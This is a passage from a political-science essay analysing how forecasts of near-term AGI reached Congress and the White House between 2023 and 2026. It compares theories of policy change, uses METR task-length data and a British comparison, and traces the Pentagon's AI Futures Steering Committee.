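The events of September 2026 look much more like a shock, since contagion between colleagues can hardly work as fast as Congress reacted. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported that a researcher leaving Anthropic had warned that AI could "kill us all in a decade". Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reported that on Wednesday of that week, Ro Khanna called for a new regulatory agency, the Florida Republican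 Anna Paulina Luna proposed a special session of Congress, and Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted urgent talks with China. Ted Cruz said on television, "This is scary stuff." Two days later, Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026) quoted a House Democrat who wanted to act "with urgency".

Some of the activity predated the warning, though. WLRN lists a bill requiring a "kill switch" for advanced AI, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, and a plan to ban superintelligence, which Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced on 3 September. The people who respond fastest to a shock may be those who were already worried. Lawmakers also reacted to the danger but dropped the researcher's "decade", and a kill switch or a new agency would make sense even to someone who expected the danger in thirty years.

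### Whether the public or Congress moves first

Members of Congress may have been following their voters. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) compared about 4.9 million public tweets that used the hashtag #AI with 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress and 5,773 New York Times articles, all from 2017 to 2019. When public tweeting rose by one standard deviation, members posted 22.4% more about AI that week than usual. A similar rise in newspaper coverage went with a 13.1% increase in members' tweets. The effect of members' tweets on public tweeting was only 2.4%.

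The 22.4% increase is about one and a half extra tweets a week from all of Congress, which normally posted fewer than seven a week about AI. A common cause could have driven both public and congressional attention in the same week, so Schiff also tested whether each group's past activity predicted what the others did later. This test gave the same order. Public tweeting accounted for 9–10% of the variation in Congress's attention to AI, and Congress had no detectable effect on the public.

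The public seemed to lead members of Congress on AI in general and on its economic benefits. There was no significant effect for ethics or for competition with other countries. Yet the share of members' AI tweets about competition rose from almost nothing to about a quarter during those three years. Schiff suggests that members may have been listening to experts instead on military and geopolitical questions. If so, the idea of a race with China reached Congress by a different route from general interest in AI.

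Schiff's models leave out focusing events, so if a big news story reached the public slightly before it reached Congress, its effect could look like public influence. People who tweet about #AI are also unrepresentative of the public, and the data end three years before ChatGPT and don't concern AGI. Still, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist and head of global affairs, would probably agree with the main result. He told Axios in *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* that politicians say they lead but typically "follow where the voters are".

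Voters have given politicians reason to worry about AI, but a politician who followed them would talk about jobs more than AGI. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll cited by Roll Call, 80% of respondents were concerned about AI, and 70% thought it would reduce job opportunities, up 14 points from a year earlier.

### Watching AI improve

On the direct learning account, officials came to believe in short timelines because AI was improving quickly, and forecasters only put numbers on progress that anyone could see. A senator who tried ChatGPT in 2022 and a much better model in 2025, for example, could notice the difference without a think tank's help.

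METR's measurements show how much AI progress there was to see. Its *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, gives the length of task that each model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. The last figure in the table comes from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which added it in May 2026.

| Model | Task length | What was happening in Washington |
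|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | In July, Bengio tells senators "a few years or decades" |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 60 minutes | In March, Buchanan expects transformative AI soon |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 214 minutes | In September, Mace mentions both "a few years" and "decades" |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 320 minutes | Congress creates the Pentagon's steering committee |
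| Claude Mythos Preview, tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours | In April, House members worry about Mythos |

(The figure for GPT-5 is higher than the 2 hours and 17 minutes that Samuel Hammond gave the House in 2025, because METR has since revised its set of tasks. A correction in March 2026 then lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.)

An official could work out a date from these figures without help. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or five and a half doublings from GPT-5's 214 minutes. If task lengths double every four to seven months, the range Hammond cited, AI would manage month-long tasks between the middle of 2027 and the end of 2028. The official would have to assume that the trend continues and that success half the time on METR's tasks, most of which involve software, indicates something about other work. Both assumptions are large, but officials could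 decide for themselves whether to accept them.

METR only began publishing these measurements in March 2025, so they can't have influenced Blumenthal six months earlier. He had to rely on his own impressions of AI and on the testimony of witnesses such as William Saunders, who compared OpenAI's new model with his own years of training for a programming competition.

Another difficulty is that talk of when AGI would arrive peaked between September 2024 and September 2025, while the task lengths kept growing after that. If officials were simply learning from progress, one might expect more of them in 2026 to predict that AGI would arrive soon. Instead they talked about what Mythos could do. This may still be direct learning, since anyone can observe a present ability, but predicting a date requires an extrapolation that most people never make.

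Some members of Congress are well placed to judge for themselves. *What Washington Says About AGI* found that three of the members most concerned about AI safety have a technical background. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, programmed neural networks at a physics laboratory in the 1990s and says he has tracked the exponential growth of AI for decades. Ted Lieu has a degree in computer science, and Don Beyer of Virginia was studying for a master's in machine learning at 75. Three people are too few to prove much, and Beyer was presumably interested in AI before he enrolled.

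Seeing AI at work doesn't always lead to alarm or a forecast. At the April 2026 roundtable, Missouri Republican Eric Burlison heard how a company had automated work in its factories and called it "the closest thing to Star Trek I've ever seen", the Associated Press reported. He later asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms.

Most of his colleagues couldn't have tested Mythos, because Anthropic had limited it to selected customers. They learned about it largely from the company's announcements. Government tests would be a more independent source, and the Commerce Department's institute has been responsible for testing new models since 2024. Officials also get private briefings. House Science Committee Republicans' *Artificial Intelligence* lists a statement that the committee's chairman, Brian Babin, issued on 15 September 2026 after a briefing on a cyber incident involving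 AI agents. Classified evaluations may have persuaded some officials that AGI was close, or left them unimpressed, but historians may not learn which for decades.

### What the companies had to gain

A company that expects AGI within three years can ask the government to help it get chips, electricity and building permits quickly, and to avoid rules that slow its work. If the first country to build AGI gains a lasting advantage, every month of delay is dangerous. The case for these requests would be much weaker if the company expected AGI in 2050.

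The companies also had many opportunities to make the case. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed the AI hearings that Blumenthal's subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, and found that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry". Senators first heard short timelines at these hearings. Toner and Saunders don't fit the pattern well, though, because both had left OpenAI and wanted stronger outside checks on the companies.

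Axios describes the lobbying of Congress on AI as heavy. Federal law requires companies to disclose how much they spend on lobbying and which issues they lobby on, but not the arguments they use, so even complete disclosures would not show whether anyone had told a senator that AGI was three years away. The companies' public requests are more informative. Anthropic has asked for stricter export controls, audits of AI's effect on jobs and more government testing of AI systems. An OpenAI paper compares the coming changes to the Industrial Revolution and proposes tax reform and a four-day working week.

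A company using AGI to get cheap electricity would not obviously want a four-day week. Axios's cynical explanation is that companies can propose sweeping ideas knowing that they will probably not be adopted, and still claim afterwards that they warned Washington.

AI companies' efforts to stop states from regulating AI are easier to explain by self-interest. The tobacco industry used the same method against the antismoking laws that Shipan and Volden studied, getting state governments to forbid stricter local rules. It didn't need to forecast a world-changing technology to do this, and neither do AI companies.

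Legislators have financial interests of their own. The news outlet Sludge found that at least 105 members of Congress had household investments in AI companies or their suppliers, worth between $75 million and $287 million. Common Dreams' *Amid Urgent Demand for Oversight, Analysis Details 105 US Lawmakers Personally Invested* reports that at least 44 of them sat on committees with a say over AI, chips or trade with China. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat with investments in several chip companies, co-sponsored a bill on AI agents that critics consider too weak because its guidelines would be voluntary. He has said a third party manages his investments. Some other members with large holdings have supported stronger regulation, so investments don't reliably predict how a member will vote.

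The events of September 2026 are difficult to explain if companies promote short timelines to get light regulation. WLRN reported that on 12 September Dario Amodei called for slower AI development and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed. President Trump replied by asking when in the history of business the leaders of an industry had called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He called the idea that AI would take over the world a "hoax".

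Companies that are already ahead might want a slowdown out of self-interest, because it could give them a rest from expensive competition or bring rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. These motives are plausible, but if calls for speed and calls for restraint both count as evidence of self-interest, nothing a company says could count against the theory. It would be stronger evidence if companies began to give later dates for AGI once early ones attracted regulation rather than contracts. The former employees are also a problem for the theory, especially Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected to lose most of his family's wealth by keeping his freedom to criticise OpenAI.

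A company's interest in a forecast makes its word weaker evidence, but doesn't make the forecast false. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an official thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI is near, and that an executive would be 90% likely to announce it if it were true and 80% likely if it were not. Hearing the announcement should raise the official's estimate to only 53%. If a disinterested expert would be 90% likely to say the same thing if it were true but only 20% likely if it were false, hearing it from the expert should raise the estimate to 82%. An official who distrusts the executive therefore has little reason to conclude that AGI is far off, and good reason to look at measurements that the company doesn't control.

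## Which account best explains the timing

Each of these explanations fits some of the record, so we can't choose between them on fit alone. Political scientists test rival explanations of a single case through process tracing, in which they look for evidence that would be expected under some explanations but not others.

*Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) describes four tests for causal explanations, and this section relies mainly on two of them. An explanation must pass a hoop test to survive, though passing proves little. For example, if Senator Blumenthal took his "one to three years" from Helen Toner, her text must have reached him before he spoke. Passing a smoking-gun test strongly confirms an explanation, while failing one weakens it only somewhat. Blumenthal gave both of Toner's ranges in the same order she did, which is hard to explain as coincidence.

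Whether a test counts as a hoop depends on the researcher's assumptions. Collier teaches the method with a Sherlock Holmes story in which one murder suspect seems too timid for a savage attack. The suspect's timidity rules him out only if we assume that timid people never kill.

### Why little happened before 2023

The forecast was already years old. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, estimated in 2011 that there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, according to *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*. By 2018 his date was ten years away, but it had had no visible effect on Congress. The forecasters also had access to policymakers. Belfield wrote in 2020 that the AI community could already reach top decision-makers in politics and companies. Congress had held its first hearing on AI, "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence", in 2016. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*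 (2024) reports that Ted Cruz spoke of an "inflection point" and called for much more investment.

Conditions already in place by 2020 can't explain a change in 2023 on their own. This is a problem for the theory of policy entrepreneurs, because much of their network existed by 2020. One could also draw an explanation from *Bridging the Gap* (2021), but it assumes that experts have much more influence when they present a united front, and the experts were still divided in 2023. Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio gave senators very different dates, and the senators took both men seriously.

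Haas and Kingdon both explain the timing better, since each expects expertise or proposals to have little effect until something disrupts normal politics. The release of ChatGPT less than six months before Sam Altman testified fits that pattern. Direct learning also passes this hoop test, because ChatGPT let officials see for themselves what AI could do. *Who Is a Stream* (Mukherjee and Howlett, 2015) quotes a description of policy entrepreneurs as "surfers waiting for the big wave", which fits a network that had been ready for years.

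However, the State Department commissioned Gladstone AI's plan in the same month that ChatGPT was released. The release came on the last day of the month, so at least one office probably didn't need the shock of ChatGPT to act.

A simpler reading is that officials heard about short timelines late because most experts came to believe in them late. Bengio told the Senate that he had recently changed his mind, and the median forecast in surveys of AI researchers moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) attributes shorter timelines to the rapid progress of the previous few years, and quotes Altman saying in early 2024 that AGI would arrive in "5 years, give or take". This reading explains the dates quite well, but it explains the sudden worry about risk less well, because famous people had been warning about AI for years.

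### Why the fear came before the dates

Officials worried about AI's dangers well before they repeated dates for AGI, perhaps because the experts themselves disagreed. *Bridging the Gap* argues for an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people who disagree about fundamentals cooperate on policies they can all accept. The 2023 statement on extinction risk was similar, since people who expected AGI in five years could sign it alongside people who expected it in fifty. Including a date would have lost the organisers signatures, so the warning that reached the public and politicians did not have one.

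Sabatier's theory would predict this, since allies need to share basic positions but can disagree about details. Kingdon's theory also fits, because a deadline means little to an official who doesn't yet see a problem. Direct learning fits too, because a present ability is easier to see than a future date.

Company interest explains the timing least well. A company hoping to win contracts or avoid regulation would do better to start by arguing that AGI is near and that the US is in a race against China. Altman started with the danger and proposed a licensing agency, though he may have hoped that licences would burden smaller rivals.

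### What changed in national security documents in late 2024

Neither the US-China commission's report nor Biden's national security memorandum, both from late 2024, gives a date for AGI. Dates were easy to find by then. Altman had given one in public, Leopold Aschenbrenner had published an essay about the prospect of AGI by 2027, and Gladstone had passed on the laboratories' estimates to the State Department. The officials and commissioners either hadn't noticed these dates or chose not to use them.

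The remaining question is why the commission took up AGI that autumn. Aschenbrenner's essay came out early enough to pass the hoop test, but no smoking-gun evidence links it to the commission's decision. A draft of the recommendation from before June 2024 would rule out the essay as its source.

The coalition theory predicts the commission's choice better than Haas's does. Congress created the commission to watch China, and the commission adopted AGI as another goal to reach before China. Haas would not expect it to take up the idea without the AI safety community's policy aims, as it did. Kingdon's framework adds little, since the commission reports every year and Biden's 2023 order had already called for the memorandum.

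AI companies also stood to gain if officials came to see them as a national security asset. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes OpenAI's argument to the government that state-level rules could "undermine" national security, and Google's request for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. The companies could make both cases without saying when AGI would arrive.

### Why both parties took part in 2025

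The policy entrepreneur account has its strongest evidence in 2025, when Republicans and Democrats both talked about AGI, although most of the dates still came from their witnesses. Vice President Vance said he had read *AI 2027*, and Samuel Hammond named Jack Clark as the source of the date he gave the House. These links show how a forecast reached a particular person or hearing, but they don't rule out that it would have arrived another way.

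Direct learning could explain why both parties were involved, because anyone could read METR's measurements, first published that March. Public opinion may also have helped. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* cites a 2023 survey to show that the industry's short forecasts were in line with public expectations. If that is right, politicians were catching up with their voters, and it is harder to explain why they were silent earlier than why they came to agree.

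*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* argues that changes in timelines often reflect funding cycles and competitive pressure. If so, company interest would directly explain the timing. Forecasts by DeepMind's founders fit this explanation poorly. In June 2025 Demis Hassabis said that AGI "will begin to happen in 2030", only two years later than the midpoint Legg had given 14 years before. The two men were not forecasting exactly the same thing, but their dates would probably have differed more if funding and competition had driven them.

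In the table, "silent" means that an explanation would have fitted equally well if events had gone the other way.

| Question | Experts | Streams | Entrepreneurs | Coalitions | Copying | Direct learning | Company interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why little before 2023? | Predicted | Predicted. Proposals wait for an event, and ChatGPT was one. | Contradicted. Much of the network was in place, yet little happened. | Silent | Silent | Predicted | Silent |
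| Why fear before dates? | Silent | Predicted | Silent | Predicted. Allies can leave out what they dispute. | Silent | Predicted | Contradicted. Altman began with danger and licences. |
| Why AGI in security documents in late 2024? | Contradicted. The commission took the idea without the experts' aims. | Silent | Predicted | Predicted. People set on beating China found a use for AGI. | Silent | Silent | Predicted |
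| Why both parties in 2025? | Silent | Silent | Predicted. Vance had read *AI 2027*. | Silent | Predicted | Predicted. Both parties could see the same progress. | Predicted |

Direct learning matches the most cells in the table, but its predictions are easy to meet because AI improved throughout these years, so it fits almost any rise in interest. It has more trouble explaining why talk of AGI dates declined after September 2025.

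### The British comparison

Britain faced the same technology and heard from many of the same advocates. In 2022, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, its government told existing regulators to take a light-touch approach to AI. A white paper published on 29 March 2023 still recommended that approach. On 12 June, Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, announced that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic would give the government early access to their models, which the magazine Dazed called "a bit of a U-turn". That November, Britain held the first international AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, and launched its AI Safety Institute. *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (Opinio Juris, 2025) reports that 29 states, including China, supported the summit's declaration.

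Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, finds that Britain changed its approach in response to a perceived crisis, which people framed as a threat to humanity. The dates support her. ChatGPT had been available for four months when the white paper came out, so its release had not been enough to change the policy. The statement on extinction risk appeared at the end of May, about two weeks before Sunak's announcement. (Governments take months to write a white paper, however, so ministers may have been reacting slowly to ChatGPT all along.)

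*A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague, 2023), a plan for AI by a former Labour prime minister and a former Conservative leader, is another possible cause of Sunak's change of direction, but it fails a hoop test on timing. It was published on 13 June, the day after he spoke, so it came too late to explain the change unless ministers had seen a draft.

Crisis framing explains the similarities between Britain and the United States better than the differences. Senators heard much the same warnings in the same months, and Biden signed his executive order days before the summit. The United States also set up its institute that November. The executive branches of both countries had acted within a year of ChatGPT's release, but Congress passed nothing on AGI until the end of 2025.

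Political institutions account for part of that difference. Sunak had a parliamentary majority and needed no vote to hold a summit or open an institute, so he could change course in 11 weeks. Biden could also act quickly by executive order, but a law had to pass a Congress in which each party controlled one chamber. Yet Britain didn't pass a law on frontier AI either. *From Turing to Tomorrow* notes that the government elected in 2024 promised one but had not passed it when the paper was written. Since a large majority in the House of Commons didn't produce a law, divided government is probably not the only reason Congress didn't pass one.

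Britain also acted without an agreed date for superintelligence. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that technical experts had no consensus on how many years it would take. The delegates at Bletchley considered existing systems fairly easy to control. Since Britain has no Congress and a much weaker sense of rivalry with China, American politics is unlikely to explain why concern about risk came before agreement on dates.

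Officials in both capitals heard the same warnings at about the same time, but local politics influenced what they did with them. According to CSIS, discussion of cyberattacks at the summit was largely about criminals and other non-state groups, whereas in Washington much of the worry was about China.

### Do the theories explain different things?

Each account might explain a different part of what happened, so there may be no need to choose one. Kingdon's streams might explain the timing, epistemic communities what people believed, entrepreneurs how the belief reached Washington, and coalitions how politicians used it. Mukherjee and Howlett suggest a similar division of labour in policymaking generally. In their model, epistemic communities define problems, and "instrument constituencies", groups attached to a particular policy tool such as emissions trading, work out solutions. Advocacy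 coalitions then compete to get their preferred solutions adopted. One person may belong to several of these groups. The overlap was large in AI policy, since Altman helped to publicise the danger, proposed a remedy and later argued against a similar one.

Cairney (2013), in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, calls this approach "complementary". Its best-known example is Graham Allison's study of the Cuban missile crisis, which explained the same events in three ways. Cairney warns that such comparisons are often desktop exercises, in which a writer takes one case and imagines how each theory would explain it. The table above is open to that criticism. Cairney calls the alternative a "shoot-out", in which researchers pick the theory that seems to perform best. Howlett et al. (2016) think policy scholars already spend too much effort on "dueling" frameworks.

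Dividing the explanation among several theories works only if each theory's part could turn out to be wrong, and two of the parts are partly wrong. The multiple streams account fits 2023 but not September 2024, when Blumenthal repeated a date for AGI although no policy window was obviously open. Epistemic communities supplied some of the content, including *AI 2027*, but many of the dates that Congress heard came from company executives or from people reporting what insiders thought. The evidence is strongest for the route through policy entrepreneurs. People also used the same forecast for opposite purposes, as the advocacy coalition theory holds.

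Two accounts together can explain the belief's history as a whole, one covering the route it took and the other the moment Washington responded. In a later addendum to his article, Collier credits the political scientist Sherry Zaks with showing that rival explanations don't have to exclude each other. To explain the timing alone, though, we still have to choose between them. If the entrepreneurs' efforts determined the timing, Washington should have responded sometime after 2019, as the network grew, and London would have had no particular reason to respond in the same months. If an event determined it, both governments should have responded soon after the event, as they did.

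### A ranking

The multiple streams account best explains the timing. There is perhaps a three-in-four chance that ChatGPT and the alarm that followed it did more than the advocates' efforts to determine when AI risk reached the agenda. Their effect on discussion of short timelines was slower. Leach treats the Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024 as a single series, and without the burst of attention in 2023, Toner and William Saunders might have had no such series to speak at. If so, multiple streams explains why officials had a place to hear about short timelines, but not why the subject came up in the month it did.

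Direct learning is a close second, and it may better explain the dates themselves. Saunders based his forecast partly on a model that OpenAI had just announced, and Hammond based his on METR's measurements. In some cases, experts learned first and then told officials. Policy entrepreneurs come third because they affected when particular people, above all Vance, heard a forecast, but had little success before 2023.

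Company interest, epistemic communities, coalitions and copying follow in that order, though the ranking is little better than a guess. Company interest is ahead of the other three because executives supplied so many of the dates. Copying is last because nobody has traced how the idea passed from one official to another.

Dated documents could overturn this ranking. If agencies had written a dozen memos about AGI before November 2022, ChatGPT would look less like a cause than like publicity for work already under way, and the explanations based on entrepreneurs or experts would rank higher. A search could start with the State Department's paperwork for the Gladstone contract, then turn to early drafts of the US-China commission's recommendation and of Section 1535. The company-interest explanation would rank much higher if internal plans showed that a laboratory was budgeting for AGI in 2040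 while its executives told Congress to expect it in 2027.

Interviews with congressional staff could settle smaller questions, such as who chose the witnesses for the September 2024 hearing and whether anyone had briefed Blumenthal on AGI before Toner's written testimony arrived. The interviews would be weaker evidence than the drafts, because people who now know how fast AI improved may wrongly remember having expected it.

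## How long the beliefs are likely to last in government

ChatGPT's release may have made officials start listening to forecasts of AGI, but they will need another reason to keep listening. Many of the officials who heard the forecasts of 2024 and 2025 will have changed jobs before 2028. Each theory of how the belief in short timelines reached Washington also implies something about what would keep it there.

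### What would keep a belief alive

Adler and Haas (1992), in *Conclusion*, the closing essay of the original studies of epistemic communities, argue that experts keep their influence mainly through the institutions they help to create and supply with their view of the world. Belief in short timelines should therefore last where someone has written it into a training course, a job or a reporting requirement, and disappear where only an adviser held it.

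Kingdon expects attention to fade. Officials may find that solving a problem costs too much, get used to it, or lose interest once it is no longer new. They may also think they have solved it, sometimes just because they passed a law. In Haas's theory, the Pentagon's steering committee keeps the idea in circulation because it has to report on AGI, but in Kingdon's, the committee may allow Congress to stop thinking about AGI.

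The advocacy coalition framework predicts that people will give up a predicted date for AGI long before they give up a basic position. A senator who wants to beat China will still want to after 2027 has passed, and an advocate who thinks advanced AI could kill everyone will still think so. Officials who learned directly from the technology should be more willing to change their minds, becoming more convinced when models improve and less convinced when models fall short of expectations, whichever party they belong to.

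The other explanations mostly imply that the belief will fade sooner. If policy entrepreneurs sustain it, it depends on people having the money and time to keep promoting it. In Shipan and Volden's study of antismoking laws, the effect of imitation wore off soonest, so an official who took up AGI because the vice president had mentioned it would probably drop it when it went out of fashion. And if companies spread short timelines for gain, executives would probably stop talking about AGI once the term became a liability, even if their engineers expected the same progress as before.

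### Staff turnover

A belief can fade from an office without anyone changing their mind. Suppose that 60% of the staff hold it, 30% of the staff leave each year, and 20% of their replacements hold it. (These numbers, like those in the later calculations, are invented.) If believers and doubters are equally likely to leave, then

h(t + 1) = 0.7 × h(t) + 0.3 × 0.2

where h(t) is the share of believers after t years. The share falls from 60% to 48% after one year, 40% after two, 34% after three and about 30% after four. In the long run it approaches 20%, whatever it was at the start, because by then almost everyone is a replacement.

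The views of the replacements therefore matter most. If the office chose or trained its recruits so that half of them held the belief, the share after four years would still be 52%. Adler and Haas expect institutions to preserve beliefs, and this is one way an institution could do so.

In real offices, colleagues persuade each other, and people who expect AGI soon may be more likely to leave for an AI company, which would speed up the decline. Nobody has published the figures needed to fit the formula to a real office. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, asked 111 national security professionals about AGI and loss of control for *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026). Nearly half serve or have served in the Defense Department (DiMolfetta, *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*, 2026). A majority put the risk of a catastrophe caused by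 AI at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of global leadership in AI, according to the institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026).

The survey had support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks. It mixed serving officials with former ones and outside experts, so it can't show what share of any one agency holds a belief. Asking everyone in the same few offices the same questions each year would show that.

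### When the date passes

An official who stays in her job may change her mind when a forecast fails. Suppose she is torn between a "near" view, which gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, and a "distant" view, which gives it 10%. She puts 60% on the near view and 40% on the distant one, so overall she thinks AGI by 2028 is 58% likely. If 2028 ends without AGI, Bayes' rule tells her to weight each view by the chance it gave to that outcome. Her confidence in the near view should become

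(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.42

or about 14%.

She should start adjusting before the end of 2028. If, within each view, the chance of AGI arriving in a given year, assuming it hasn't already, is the same for 2026, 2027 and 2028, her confidence in the near view should fall to about 42% after one year without AGI and 26% after two. That assumes she learns nothing else, but she probably would. For example, an AI system that could do a month of skilled work would be evidence for the near view even if nobody called it AGI.

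Less confident forecasts lose less credibility when they miss. If the near view had given AGI only a 60% chance by 2028, she would still put 40% on that view after a miss. An advocate who presents a date as almost certain may win more attention now, but will lose more credibility if AGI hasn't arrived by then.

The calculation also holds only if people can agree on whether AGI has arrived. Because so many definitions are in use, a company could announce that it had built AGI, a sceptic could deny it, and both could keep their earlier beliefs. Forecasters can also move a date, which is reasonable when the evidence changes. But an official who accepts 2031 in place of 2028 with the same confidence has not learned from the failed forecast.

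If 2028 passes without AGI, an official may also lose confidence in the people who gave her that date. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, blames early dates for making governments covet the technology. He also fears a "boy-who-cried wolf situation" when true AGI does arrive. An official who trusted the forecasters less would then give too little weight to a correct warning.

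### The handover of January 2025

When Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden, the White House replaced nearly all its political staff at once. In the turnover formula, this raises the share who leave from 30% to almost 100%, so the share of believers should immediately match the share among the newcomers.

Three days after revoking Biden's executive order on AI, Trump told officials to find measures agencies had taken under it and suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with his new policy. Jake Sullivan and Ben Buchanan left government when Biden did, and Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the AI Safety Institute, left in February.

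Several of Biden's AI policies survived the revocation of his order, at least in part. Trump did not revoke Biden's National Security Memorandum along with the order, and the AI Safety Institute went on testing models under its new name. The Commerce Department withdrew a sweeping rule on chip exports that Biden had issued in his last days in office, but it kept the basic controls of 2022. Biden's January 2025 order to speed up the building of data centres lasted until July, when Trump replaced it with one that had much the same aim.

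Adler and Haas are partly right about this episode, because work that career staff were already doing outlasted an order that depended on one president's signature. But the work that lasted was mostly on model testing and competition with China, neither of which had ever depended on a prediction of when AGI would arrive.

The coalition framework better explains why those parts lasted. Officials in both administrations wanted America to stay ahead of China and treated rapid military use of AI as a way to do so. In June 2026, Trump issued his own national security memorandum on AI. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) report in *The NDAA* that it gave the Pentagon and intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their procurement so they could quickly adopt the most advanced models. Biden had also pressed agencies in his memorandum to adopt such models faster.

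The two administrations differed more over safety. Basumallik and colleagues quote a January 2026 strategy memo in which Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, accepted that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That September, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, rejected calls for a slowdown as "unilateral disarmament", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*.

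The new administration could get short timelines from the same outside sources as the old one, so it did not need to inherit them. *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* (2025), a Foreign Affairs essay by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports that Sam Altman told Trump days before the inauguration that AGI would arrive during his term. Vice President Vance had read *AI 2027* by May. The share of newcomers who hold the belief therefore depends partly on who can reach them in their first months. This favours the theory of policy entrepreneurs. It also favours the company-interest explanation, because the chief executive of an AI company can speak to a president-elect more easily than most forecasters can.

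### GPT-5 and the "AGI delusion"

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Altman had raised expectations by comparing the company's research to the Manhattan Project, and many users were disappointed. Within days David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that the "doomer" narratives had been wrong. In those narratives, one leading model would improve itself and leave all the others behind. Sacks argued that the best models were instead performing about equally well and that the companies kept overtaking each other.

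The speed of his reaction fits direct learning. But the lesson he drew suited his existing opposition to heavy regulation, and he didn't conclude that the race with China mattered any less. His argument was better evidence against one company pulling far ahead than against short timelines, since several companies could stay close together and all reach AGI in 2028.

Horowitz and Kahn, who had both worked on AI policy at the Pentagon under Biden, published their essay the following month. They argued that Washington should plan for a long competition with China, because researchers can't agree on what AGI is and a race to build it therefore has no clear finish line. They also argued that existing models still reasoned shallowly, lacked long-term memory and made things up, and that even a transformative invention takes a long time to spread. The German engineer Nicolaus Otto built his engine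 in 1876, for example, but Ford came to dominate the early car market because of how it made cars rather than how it designed engines.

Horowitz and Kahn wanted the government to train its staff to use AI, modernise its data systems and buy useful tools. They pointed out that China planned widespread use of AI across particular industries by 2027, and warned that, by some estimates, more than 80% of AI projects fail to deliver results. But they didn't want officials to stop thinking about AGI, and they acknowledged that their policies on research and electricity would also bring more advanced systems closer. So an official could accept their whole argument and keep much of the same budget.

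They cited GPT-5 as a normal advance rather than a breakthrough. In the same month, Samuel Hammond told the House that the length of the tasks GPT-5 could complete was part of a rapid trend. Both descriptions can be accurate, because steady exponential growth doesn't require any single model to be a breakthrough. An official who relied on first impressions of GPT-5 had a reason to expect AGI later, but she would have had little reason to change her mind if she relied on METR's measurements.

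Some of the companies' language softened too. Horowitz and Kahn quote Altman calling AGI "not a useful concept" that August, months after he had promised it to Trump. That is roughly what the company-interest explanation predicts when a product disappoints. But the term is vague, and Altman could have dropped it for that reason without expecting slower progress.

Interest in AGI persisted in Washington. On 18 September, six weeks after GPT-5 came out, the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute held a forum for policymakers and experts in the Capitol. The federation's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) records that participants discussed possible warning signs and "no-regrets" actions, meaning measures worth taking however AI developed. In December, Congress created the Pentagon's steering committee. Officials began to mention dates for AGI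 less often that autumn, but they kept preparing for it.

Officials didn't return to short AGI timelines in 2026, even though METR found that AI models could complete increasingly long tasks. They may have become wary of predicting dates after the disappointment over GPT-5, or they may have found a present danger easier to explain to voters.

A fall in the financial markets could be a harder test of these beliefs than one disappointing model. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, puts the chance of AGI appearing in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at about zero. He worries that investors will lose faith in AI and that the resulting financial crisis could harm global security more than any intelligence explosion. A crash would give officials several of Kingdon's reasons to lose interest at once, because AI would look expensive and stale just as they had to deal with the economy. It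 would also reduce the fortunes that pay for fellowships and advocacy groups.

But a crash would be weak evidence about AGI, because investors can lose money on a technology that works. Lindsay's view would probably change little in either direction. Someone who starts with a probability near zero needs extraordinary evidence to change their mind, so confident disbelief can last as long in government as confident belief.

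### From an AGI committee to an "AI Futures" committee

A week before GPT-5's release, Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced S. 2604 (2025), a bill to create a Pentagon committee on AGI. Lawmakers included a version of it in the compromise defence bill they unveiled in early December, DefenseScoop reported. After considerable changes, it became law on 18 December as Section 1535.

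| | Rounds's bill | Section 1535 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
| Definition of AGI | AI with the potential to match or exceed people at most cognitive tasks | None |
| Technologies to study | Those that "would support" achieving AGI | Those that "could enable" AGI, across several time horizons |
| Strategy | How to adopt AGI, including ways to pay for it such as loans and purchase commitments | How to adopt and oversee "advanced or general purpose" AI, including ways for people to override it |
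| Meetings | No minimum | At least one every three months |
| Report due | 31 January 2027 | 31 January 2027 |
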